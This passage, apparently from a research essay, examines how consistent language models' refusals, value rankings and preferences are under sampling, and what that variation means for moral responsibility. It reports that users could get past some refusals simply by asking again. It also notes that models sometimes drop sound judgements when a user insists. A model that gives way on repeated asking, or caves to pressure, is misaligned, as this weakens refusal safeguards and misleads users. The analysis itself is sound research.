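Averaged over the four models, the five responses to a request differed in category for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of the differences at temperature 0 were the judge's mistakes. For nine requests, Qwen 2.5 wrote exactly the same response five times, but the judge gave the copies different labels.

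Instability was concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether complying would do harm. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted requests into these groups by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but the difference is large.

Users could easily get past some refusals by asking again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once. For half of those, a user could expect full compliance within about two attempts. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

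### Long answers

People usually read answers longer than a single letter or a refusal, and they may infer a model's values from the arguments it puts first. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to list arguments about everyday dilemmas and public issues, starting with those that expressed the values the models most preferred. They used GPT-4o to identify the values in each argument, then ranked the values by how early they tended to appear.

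One study sampled ten long responses at temperature 0.9 and compared the resulting rankings of values. For most models, the rankings agreed with each other to a statistically significant degree. Agreement was higher after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and higher for everyday dilemmas than for public issues. OLMo 7B had little consistent order of values.

A model's ranking of values also depended on the form of the answer. The values it favoured in one-line decisions correlated only weakly with those it put first in long answers, and asking for five arguments instead of ten or 20 changed the order. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC, which found almost no correlation (a median of 0.04) between the same model's ranking of values from a questionnaire and its ranking from free-text responses to situations.

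These weak correlations don't necessarily mean that the model's values changed, because the order of arguments may follow essay-writing conventions and GPT-4o may have mislabelled some values. But if two methods of measuring a model's values disagree this much, at least one of them is measuring something else.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies defined stability differently. Didenko et al. and *Knowing But Not Doing* compared totals over many questions, whereas Larsen compared individual decisions. If a model refuses each of 1,000 requests with a probability of 0.90, it will usually refuse between 881 and 919 in each round, so its refusal rate will look almost constant. Yet its decisions will differ between any two rounds on about 180 requests. Researchers would therefore call the same model stable if they compared refusal rates and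 unstable if they counted changed decisions.

How close the options are in probability matters just as much. Two sampled answers to the doctor's question disagree 42% of the time, but they would disagree only about 2% of the time if the preferred answer had a probability of 0.99. The same model with the same settings will therefore look steady when tested on requests about self-harm and erratic when tested on requests about copyright.

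The task also determines how far a small difference can spread. A model that picks A or B without reasoning can diverge at only one point, while one that ranks 140 statements or writes ten arguments can diverge at hundreds, and each choice affects those that follow. This is why repeated answers at temperature 0 can differ substantially in one study and hardly at all in another.

None of the studies compares every source of variation on the same questions. But in those that measured sampling alongside wording, context or role, sampling affected the overall pattern less. So the doctor should worry less about the six "hide" answers in her 20 than about whether the model would still lean towards "tell" if she asked for a letter to the family or a page for the hospital's website.

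### A stable centre with scatter around it

If a model's individual answers vary but their average is stable, it seems natural to treat the average as the model's values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach with 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They represent each model as a cloud of points in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of Schwartz's value types. They call the scatter "swing" and the model's pull towards the centre of its cloud "rigidity", and they conclude that language models have values.

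Each model's cloud was built from its answers to 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, asked against 625 different backgrounds. The backgrounds combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. On average, the centres of the clouds for closed commercial models were 0.98 units from the human average, while the typical distance between people was 0.53. The clouds were also compact, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than the most uniform national group in the survey.

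The scatter in these clouds has little to do with random sampling. Pairing 242 questions with 625 backgrounds gives 151,250 combinations, and the paper's totals work out to only one or two answers per combination. The width of a cloud therefore mainly reflects how much a model's answers depend on the situation described in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that models' answers vary when the prompt stays the same comes from a different task, predicting which emoji belonged with a tweet. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to make each prediction five times at temperature 0.2. More than half of the tweets received inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematics problems stayed consistent. The models also often repeated the same wrong emoji, which the researchers interpret as rigidity. But the task requires predicting someone else's behaviour, so a model could do it badly and still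 weigh honesty against compassion the same way every time.

The comparison with national groups is also problematic because it compares differences between people with differences between one system's answers in different situations. The fair comparison would be between the model and one person who answered the survey against all 625 backgrounds, and her answers might also vary less than her country's do.

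Any collection of scores has an average, so the existence of one is very weak evidence that a model has values. An average that reflected what the questions were about would be stronger evidence, and the findings on this are mixed. In favour of values, the situations easily shifted scores for power, stimulation and hedonism but barely moved those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The averages also differed from model to model. A random process that ignored the content of the questions would not produce this pattern.

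However, a model's habits in answering questionnaires can look like values. According to Didenko and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree that they talk a lot usually disagree that they are quiet. The models tended to agree with both statements or reject both, and such habits accounted for 81–90% of the variance in their responses, compared with 9–16% in people's. A model that always prefers the upper end of a scale would have a very stable typical answer across repeated samples. Zhang and colleagues reverse the scoring of some questions, which reduces this problem only for values that have enough normally scored and reverse-scored questions.

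Survey answers are also a poor guide to other choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, models' answers to a values questionnaire correlated at only about 0.3 with the actions they chose in the Reddit dilemmas. The average of a model's survey answers may therefore not reflect the values that guide its advice. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.4, so this result is no reason to say that people have values and models don't.

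Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that a model's average survey profile is fairly steady, differs from those of other models, and shifts with the situation in partly predictable ways. It is therefore reasonable to look for lasting tendencies behind the variation between sampled answers. But nobody has shown that the same profile governs choices in other kinds of task, so the evidence does not establish that those tendencies are values.

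### When uniformity is a bad sign

Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had self-correlations of 1.00 at both temperatures. This may reflect unusually firm priorities, but a model that ignored the content of the 140 statements and copied them in the order of the prompt would get the same score. Shuffling the statements before each run would distinguish the two explanations, because a model with real priorities would still put the same statements at the top.

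The same doubt applies to the cultural scenarios. At temperature 0, the median intraclass correlation across repeated runs of a scenario was 0.985 among the 20 models. This shows little more than that the models repeated themselves when random sampling was off, though it counts as excellent reliability by the usual standards. Didenko and colleagues calculate that the thousands of responses from each model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, roughly one per scenario.

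The options also stayed in the same order throughout. An automatic check could identify the freer or more secular option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore seem both consistent and strongly committed to freedom and secularism. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the records don't show which models it tested or how many scenarios it used.

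Steadiness across roles is equally hard to interpret. The share of choices in favour of personal freedom varied by 0.11 across the four roles for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have firmer commitments, but it might also be failing to respond to a relevant difference between the roles, since someone may reasonably defend a stranger's right to defy her family but hesitate to defy a client's family on the client's behalf. In the experiments on writing context, the smallest model was the steadiest and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the most, so steadiness did not indicate greater ability.

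*Knowing But Not Doing* found that ten models from American and Chinese companies had almost the same profile of values in the Reddit dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that current training gives models strikingly similar moral outlooks.

Part of the contrast between the models and people comes from the amount of data. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, while each person answered about 110, so chance affected the human profiles far more. The average profile of all 47 people correlated at 0.99 with that of the models.

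The answer options may explain much of the remaining agreement. In one dilemma, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old son will meet his father's new partner at a play day, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted, arranging a meeting about the agreement, and appealing to family traditions. Most advisers would probably suggest the meeting, whatever they thought about power or tradition in general. If many questions have one option that reads like sensible advice, models and people will converge on it, and the profiles will mostly reflect how the options were written.

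People were much less consistent when they saw a question twice. In a single session of about two hours, the survey repeated five dilemmas with the options reordered, and participants chose the same action only 69% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer to a closely balanced question is more consistent than these participants, but it may be no more committed to the value its answer seems to express.

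## How to test whether varying choices express one set of preferences

Three different models could have given the doctor 14 "tell" answers and six "hide" answers. The first strongly favours telling, but its answers fluctuate so much that it still chooses "hide" 30% of the time. The second favours telling only slightly, but its answers fluctuate so little that it also chooses "tell" 70% of the time. The third is the mixture described earlier, with a firmly frank character in 70% of conversations and a firmly protective one in the rest.

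Drawing 2,000 answers instead of 20 would not distinguish the three models, because each would answer "tell" about 1,400 times. The doctor has to change what she asks. She can add a minor reason for telling the patient, and she can ask a related question in which openness also competes with protection.

| Model | Effect of a minor reason for telling | Agreement between answers to two related questions |
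|---|---|---|
| Noisy preference | The rate of "tell" rises slightly | About 58% |
| Near indifference | The rate jumps | About 58% |
| One character per conversation | The rate rises slightly, if at all | Up to 100% |

### What a 70% choice rate reveals

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to turn choice frequencies into distances. He assumed that an option's worth to someone varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. Applied to the doctor's model, the reasoning goes as follows:

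1. On each occasion, telling has a worth drawn from a bell curve with average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Hiding has a worth drawn from its own bell curve, with average $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$.
2. The model answers "tell" when the worth of telling minus the worth of hiding is above zero.
3. If the two worths vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is $\mu_t - \mu_h$ and its variance is $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_h^2$.
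4. The share of that curve above zero depends only on how many of its own standard deviations separate its average from zero.

This gives

$$P(\text{tell}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_t - \mu_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_h^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Since $\Phi(0.52)$ is about 0.70, a 70% choice rate means that telling is worth more on average by about 0.52 standard units. A rate of 60% corresponds to 0.25 units and a rate of 90% to 1.28.

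The formula also shows why a single choice frequency cannot distinguish a noisy preference from near indifference. An average difference of 5.2 with a spread of 10 gives a frequency of 70%, and so does an average difference of 0.052 with a spread of 0.1.

For one-word answers, a close variant of Thurstone's model holds exactly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. The doctor therefore knows how much noise the sampler adds, and that the scores for "tell" and "hide" differ by about 0.85. She still doesn't know whether that gap is large for this model, because that depends on how far an ordinary reason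 would move the scores.

### Adding a minor reason

Suppose the doctor adds a minor reason to tell: the patient once mentioned liking to be kept informed. In one model, this raises the rate of "tell" from 70% to 73%, an increase of 0.09 standard units. The original lean of 0.52 units was about six times as large as that increase, so the model had a real preference with a lot of noise around it. In another model, the same sentence raises the rate from 70% to 97%, an increase of 1.36 units. The original lean was less than half as large as that increase, so this model was close to indifferent.

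Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test in *Utility Engineering*. They asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders. When they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. A constant slight bias towards "A" that decides only close cases would produce the same answers. On either reading, the model values $3,000 and the car about equally. Testing sums between $1,000 and $10,000, such as $2,500 and $3,500, would show how close the two are.

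Buchanan and Foster found a related pattern when they had twelve models choose between investments. Reordering the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The order of preference was fairly stable, and the instability appeared only when a model was nearly indifferent between the investments. A split that shifts when the doctor reorders her options may therefore mean that the model rates them almost equally, not that it lacks a preference.

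### Asking a related question

To test whether the answers come from one character, the doctor needs a second dilemma that the model also answers 70/30, such as whether to tell a patient's adult son about a hereditary risk that his mother would rather keep private. The answers to the two dilemmas would match 58% of the time if they were independent, and nearly always if they came from one firm character.

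Asking both questions in the same conversation could make the answers match too often, because the model might give the second answer just to stay consistent with the first. Asking them in two new conversations would make the answers match too rarely. The network begins every conversation in the same state, so anything that makes one conversation frank and another protective must be in the text sampled so far, and two new conversations share no such text. Even if the model kept firmly to one character within each conversation, a new character would be sampled each time, and the answers would match only 58% of the time.

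The solution is to let a conversation develop and then split it:

1. The doctor asks the model to discuss what doctors owe their patients, without asking for a verdict on either case, and saves 100 different openings.
2. She makes two copies of each opening, then asks about the patient in one copy and about the son in the other.
3. She counts how often the two answers match when they share an opening, and how often they match when they come from different openings.

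With 100 openings, independent answers would usually match between 48 and 68 times. An intermediate result is also informative. If the opening accounts for half of the variance in the answers and makes openness equally likely in both cases, the answers will match about 79% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder used this kind of branching and found that about half of the variation in stated beliefs came from differences between lines of reasoning. They did not ask for a number during the shared reasoning, so that the reasoning would inform the later answers without fixing them. They also asked copies of each line further questions. A model's probability estimates and decisions generally predicted each other better when they came from the same line of reasoning than from different ones, sometimes by a wide margin. The models formed their beliefs partly as they reasoned, and the same could be true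 of a leaning towards honesty.

Copies might match because of a particular argument in their shared opening rather than because of a character. For example, the opening might say that patients usually cope better than their families expect, which is a reason for openness in both medical cases. That argument is irrelevant to whether to tell a buyer about a fault in a used car, but a frank character would favour telling the buyer too. The doctor should therefore include at least one question from an unrelated area.

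One set of weights can plausibly support several sets of preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave Gemma-3-27B fifteen character descriptions and measured its preferences among 500 tasks under each description and with none. They then picked six characters whose preferences were clearly different, treating two characters as near-duplicates if their preferences correlated above 0.75. The researchers assigned these characters, whereas the branching test would check whether a model drifts into different ones by chance when nobody asks it to.

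### From one pair to 500 outcomes

We can't learn much about a whole set of preferences from two options, but with three, Thurstone's model makes predictions that can fail. Suppose the model prefers "ask her first" to "tell" 70% of the time, and "tell" to "hide" 70% of the time. If all three options are equally noisy, it should prefer "ask her first" to "hide" about 85% of the time, since the distances add up to 1.05 standard units. If some options are noisier than others, any rate from 70% upwards is possible. A rate of 40% would mean that the preferences run in a circle, which no single ranking with independent noise can explain.

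To apply this idea, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own average worth and its own amount of noise. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If every choice were a coin toss, the probability that three outcomes form a cycle would be 25%. In the largest models it was below 1%.

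The fitted scores also predicted choices better in larger models. Changing the temperature barely affected the scores, with correlations above 0.99 in the two models the researchers checked. They conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

The result is good evidence that the models don't choose at random, but avoiding cycles is a fairly easy test to pass. Many of the outcomes are so far apart that even crude values would be enough to rank them, as with half a million dollars and an asteroid impact. Sets of three with such large gaps will almost never form a cycle. A ranking can also be free of cycles without reflecting values, as it would be if a model always picked the longer sentence.

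Some other results make such a shallow rule unlikely. GPT-4o's scores changed little when the researchers translated the outcomes into six other languages or relabeled the options. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average worth of its possible outcomes, which a preference for long sentences would not produce. However, Trhlik and colleagues later found that exchange rates derived from such scores shift when the choice is part of a writing task.

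### Strengthening one option in steps

Ajayi and colleagues devised a harder test using some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, by changing a single property. For instance, the versions of an outcome about receiving a generator could range from a very poor generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 of these seven-version ladders after checking that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked the versions as intended. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose the outcome at least as often with each step up the ladder, so they counted any drop in how often the model chose it as a failure.

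On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Yet when the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, such as an excellent generator and a good one, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The good version still sometimes did better than the excellent one when each was compared with the same unrelated statement.

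The test is so strict that noise alone could make a coherent model fail it. Suppose the model's true choice rate rises by five percentage points per step, from 35% to 65%. With 20 independent draws at each step, the observed rate has about a 32% chance of falling at any given step. The model would pass the whole test about one time in ten at best.

That calculation doesn't apply directly to this study, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0. The 20 trials were mainly repetitions of two answers, one for each order of the options, so sampling noise cannot explain many of the reversals. But with greedy decoding, the recorded rate can drop from 100% to 0% when the probability of choosing the generator falls only from 0.51 to 0.49 between two steps. Each version had only one wording, and an awkward phrase could easily cause a fall that small. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that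 models may not be able to distinguish some neighbouring versions.

They describe a check for noise that simulates new answers from the observed choice rates, but do not report its results. Even so, the check could not distinguish a genuine reversal from an effect of wording. If one awkward phrase led a model to choose the generator in 20 trials out of 20, every simulation would also produce 20 out of 20, and the slip would pass the check as a genuine reversal. Using several wordings per step and reading probabilities directly from an open model would be a better safeguard. With sampled answers, the researchers would need nearly 400 draws per step to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50%.

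Reasoning reduced the number of reversals in most of the models tested with and without it. With reasoning, the pass rate rose from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3% to 58.2% for its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, but fell from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5.

Part of the improvement may also come from models that stop responding to the ladder. A choice rate that stays the same at all seven steps passes the test, so a model that always rejected the generator, however good it was, would get a perfect score. With reasoning on, the share of comparisons with a clear upward trend fell in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 77.2% to 66.3% in the standard version. That would happen if reasoning made the models more decisive, with one side winning at every step. This pattern is compatible with coherent values, but it would also appear if a model's choices no longer depended on the generator's quality.

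The study therefore shows that a ranking that fits choices among a fixed list of outcomes may poorly predict how those choices change when one outcome improves. It does not establish how much of this failure comes from incoherent preferences and how much from near-ties that greedy decoding exaggerates.

### One ranking or several

Researchers who fit a single set of scores usually treat all remaining variation as noise. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers what a model would pay for features of a hotel room, rejects a method that allows for several sets of preferences on the grounds that the variability "reflects sampling noise". This assumption could be wrong, because choices made by several characters can look incoherent when combined, even if each character's preferences are coherent.

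Suppose three characters are equally likely to answer the doctor:

| Character | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Tell | Ask her first | Hide |
| Cautious | Ask her first | Hide | Tell |
| Protective | Hide | Tell | Ask her first |

Each character ranks the three options consistently, but their combined choices form a cycle. Across many conversations, "tell" beats "ask her first" two times in three, "ask her first" beats "hide" two times in three, and "hide" beats "tell" two times in three.

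*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looks for this kind of mixture in seven open models. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

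Their claim that no single ranking could explain the results is too strong. Their test assumes that every option is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. With unequal noise, a model that follows one ranking could choose A over B almost every time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C only 69% of the time. The test would count this as a violation. A genuine circle, like the one involving the athlete, is harder to explain by unequal noise.

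The extra rankings are not necessarily characters with different values either. Accounting for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, even though values play no part in those answers. The model may have relied on different cues in different comparisons, such as how famous a city is. But one ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas. The branching test would still be necessary to check whether a ranking lasts through a conversation, because this method treats every comparison as a fresh draw from the mixture.

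### Asking about the same preference in different ways

If a model has one set of preferences, its answers to different kinds of question should be consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the highest price the user would pay for an item. In separate prompts, they asked how far the price of one offer would have to change before the user was indifferent between it and another. If the user would pay up to $300 for one room and $220 for another, and both cost $200, the price of the better room should have to rise by $80 to make the user indifferent.

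Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the results, which let them separate sampling noise from disagreements between answers that would persist however often they asked. In five models, no single set of dollar values could account for the answers in any of the nine groups of questions. In the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, four of the nine groups could not be accounted for in this way. The typical error was between 2% and 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels.

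The models were judging a user's preferences, so these inconsistencies may reflect poor estimates rather than conflicts in any values of their own. Most of the disagreements were also about amounts. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion about beliefs. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases, at temperature 1 and in separate requests. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet or to test a patient for kidney disease. They then assumed that one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, underlay all 16 answers to a case, and tried to predict some of the answers from the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80%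 to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder allowed each decision prompt its own scale, so they were testing whether the answers rise and fall together. Ford and colleagues required the amounts to match. Two thermometers that always differ by three degrees would pass the first test and fail the second. For a claim that a model values honesty, it matters more that the answers move together. The doctor could test this by asking for a rating, a one-word decision and a draft letter in each of many dilemmas, then checking whether the ratings predict the decisions and the letters. Sampling noise would make individual answers vary but wouldn't hide the relationship.

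### Choices that do not work as incentives

People usually try harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models also try harder for the outcomes they choose. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and the researchers fitted Thurstone scores to these choices. The scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

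The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. According to the prompt, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

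The models could do better. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that they needed to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences behind them affect behaviour in other settings.

This is a serious problem for treating fitted scores as goals that a model pursues. It is less of a problem for the claim that a model values honesty, because a conscientious translator also does equally good work for causes she likes more and less. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were also good, since they involved saving lives. But when the promised outcome was harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had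 probably trained the models to oppose, so the effect may not extend to milder preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that fitted scores carried over somewhat to free-form answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

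## What variation means for responsibility

Suppose the doctor had asked only once, received one of the "hide" answers, and followed it. The patient died a month later without phoning her estranged brother, whom she would have called had she known how ill she was. Her brother now wants to know who is to blame.

He might blame the model for that one answer, or for its tendency to give such answers 30% of the time. He might also blame the developer that trained the model, the company that built a medical product on it, or the doctor who relied on it. Randomness affects each kind of blame differently.

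The answer clearly helped cause the harm, but something can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch. She may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect an explosion.

### Attributability and accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses what she values. She is accountable for it if other people may fairly blame her or demand that she make amends. A six-year-old who smashes his sister's toy out of jealousy shows what he cares about at that moment, but few people would hold him to account as they would an adult.

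According to *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, later writers treated attributability and accountability as competing theories of responsibility, but Watson did not. Watson's view suits language models better, because a model's tendency might express a value even if it makes no sense to resent or punish the model.

The 30% rate is easier to attribute to the model than the single answer, because luck explains which answer the model gave but not how likely that answer was. If the model also gives weight to sparing patients distress when the question is reworded and in related dilemmas, the rate reflects how it balances that against honesty. The brother could attribute more of a single answer to the model if it had reasoned first and overlooked the patient's old request to hear everything, because the answer would then be due to poor attention as well as bad luck.

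Rarer answers reveal less about what an agent favours. Nobody would infer Stan's values from the 22 replays in 1,000 in which he walks past the victim. But if a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 draws, that rate accurately describes how reliably it avoids giving such help, even if the one bad answer reveals little about what the model usually favours.

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues that a complete theory of responsibility needs a third kind, answerability, which roughly means being open to a demand for one's reasons. The doctor can ask the model why it said "hide", and it will probably offer a sensible defence. If the random number had been lower, the model would have said "tell" and defended that just as readily. Its defence may give fair reasons for hiding the truth, but it cannot explain why the one-word answer was "hide" rather than "tell".

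### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet denies that language models can be morally responsible for anything. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
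4. Models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, lack both of the things named in step 2.
5. They are therefore not morally responsible.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and it means something to her. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the first kind of meaning intrinsic and the second derived, and classes the meaning of a model's outputs as derived. Keshet bases the need for commitment on a contrast between someone who deliberately deceives another person and someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, since only the deceiver has done something she can defend or disown.

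Keshet discusses sampling because varied answers can look like choices among alternatives. He replies that a random draw involves no endorsement of the result. This is convincing, but it refutes only the view that a model chooses freely because its answers vary, and it does little to support his conclusion. Step 4 applies equally to a model under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. Keshet also says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism, so his argument doesn't imply that a being with real commitments would lose its responsibility if its choices varied a little.

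The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 4. Keshet supports it with John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning. He adds that a model's behaviour comes from statistical correlations rather than control by reasons.

That last contrast is doubtful, because a system might respond to reasons *by means of* the correlations it has learned. List similarly points out that a person's neurons fire whenever she votes, but she still votes for a party because of its policies. Keshet also says that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. This is partly a claim about behaviour, so the doctor could test it by showing the model both statements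 and asking which it stands by.

No such test would show whether a commitment means anything *to* the model, which is what Keshet requires. Someone who accepts this requirement and thinks models fail it will deny that models are accountable at any sampling temperature.

### Responding to reasons

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a less demanding account, which Kearns and Mele quote at length. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation. This has three parts:

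- **Receptivity.** The mechanism recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible situation, the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
- **Ownership.** The agent has made the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it.

None of these conditions rules out chance. The doctor's model would show receptivity if it answered "tell" more or less often depending on the patient's wishes, but still 70% of the time when only her hair colour changed.

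Testing reactivity takes more care with a sampled system. If the doctor adds a strong reason to hide the truth, the model will answer "hide" in some draws even if it ignores the reason, because it already did so 30% of the time. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model reacted to the reason, so she has to check whether the rate of "hide" answers changes.

Ownership is the hardest condition for a model to meet. A developer can easily train a model to write that it takes responsibility, and the sentence would look the same whether or not the model actually took it. Fischer and Ravizza's account has much the same difficulty here as Keshet's.

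The size of the chance may matter too. Kearns and Mele note that a compatibilist could dismiss a tiny risk of a decision going wrong, yet still worry about responsibility when two opposite decisions each have a significant chance until the last moment. They also mention that chance might reduce responsibility without removing it. On that view, a refusal with a probability of 0.999 is nearly as attributable to the model as a certain one, while a one-word answer from a 70/30 split is much less so.

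Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tried to show that language models respond to reasons even with sampling switched off (temperature 0). The study gave models moral dilemmas, introduced complications such as personal relationships and social pressure, and asked the models to review their decisions. Porter argues that they adjusted their judgements in a way that amounts to a degree of free will. Temperature 0 was a good choice because it makes random draws an unlikely explanation for the changes. But Porter counts only a failure to change as evidence against the hypothesis, and a model can change its answer without a good reason, such as when it gives up a sound judgement because the user insists. A better test would include bad reasons, which should not change the answer.

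### Functional free will

List's account of free will also has three conditions. The system must have open options, have control, and act towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. To find out whether a system qualifies, List asks whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat does not qualify, because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well.

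Free will in this sense does not require unpredictability. List avoids alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it. For the same reason, a model that always answered "tell" could have this kind of free will, and sampling would not strengthen the case that it does.

Variation can still be evidence against a model's agency. List considers the objection that language models answer different users and prompts inconsistently, and so might lack stable states of the required kind. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that accurate internal beliefs could help a model predict text, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question. On this approach, a 70/30 split in a model's answers is compatible with agency if the split shifts sensibly with the facts, but variation that no set of goals helps to explain would count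 against it.

Unlike List, the philosopher Frank Martela claims that a current system has free will. His 2025 paper applies List's three conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to fictional killer drones. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that people have to assume free will to understand and predict such agents.

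Neither List nor Martela thinks free will is enough for moral responsibility. List says that great apes plausibly have free will, but that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which nonhuman animals largely lack. Martela calls free will one key condition, but suggests that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent.

The word "move" is misleading, because one party can become responsible without making another less so. Someone who hires an assassin is fully responsible for the murder, even though the assassin is too. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List's view, raises the related danger of "algorithmic responsibility evasion". A company could not excuse itself by proving that its model had free will.

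### Two runs, one character

Kant held that luck should not affect moral judgement. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) shows how far ordinary judgements depart from this. Suppose a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has little to reproach himself with, although he was just as negligent and had no control over whether a child appeared. Nagel finds it hard to give up either the principle that people are responsible only for what they control or the habit of judging them by results, and he offers no way to reconcile the two.

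The same puzzle arises in criminal law, where luck can determine whether an offender is executed. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and put their victims at equal risk, but Dee hits and Dum misses. Dee is executed for murder, while Dum serves a short sentence for attempted murder. Lewis observes that this luck makes no difference to what the men are like or how they acted.

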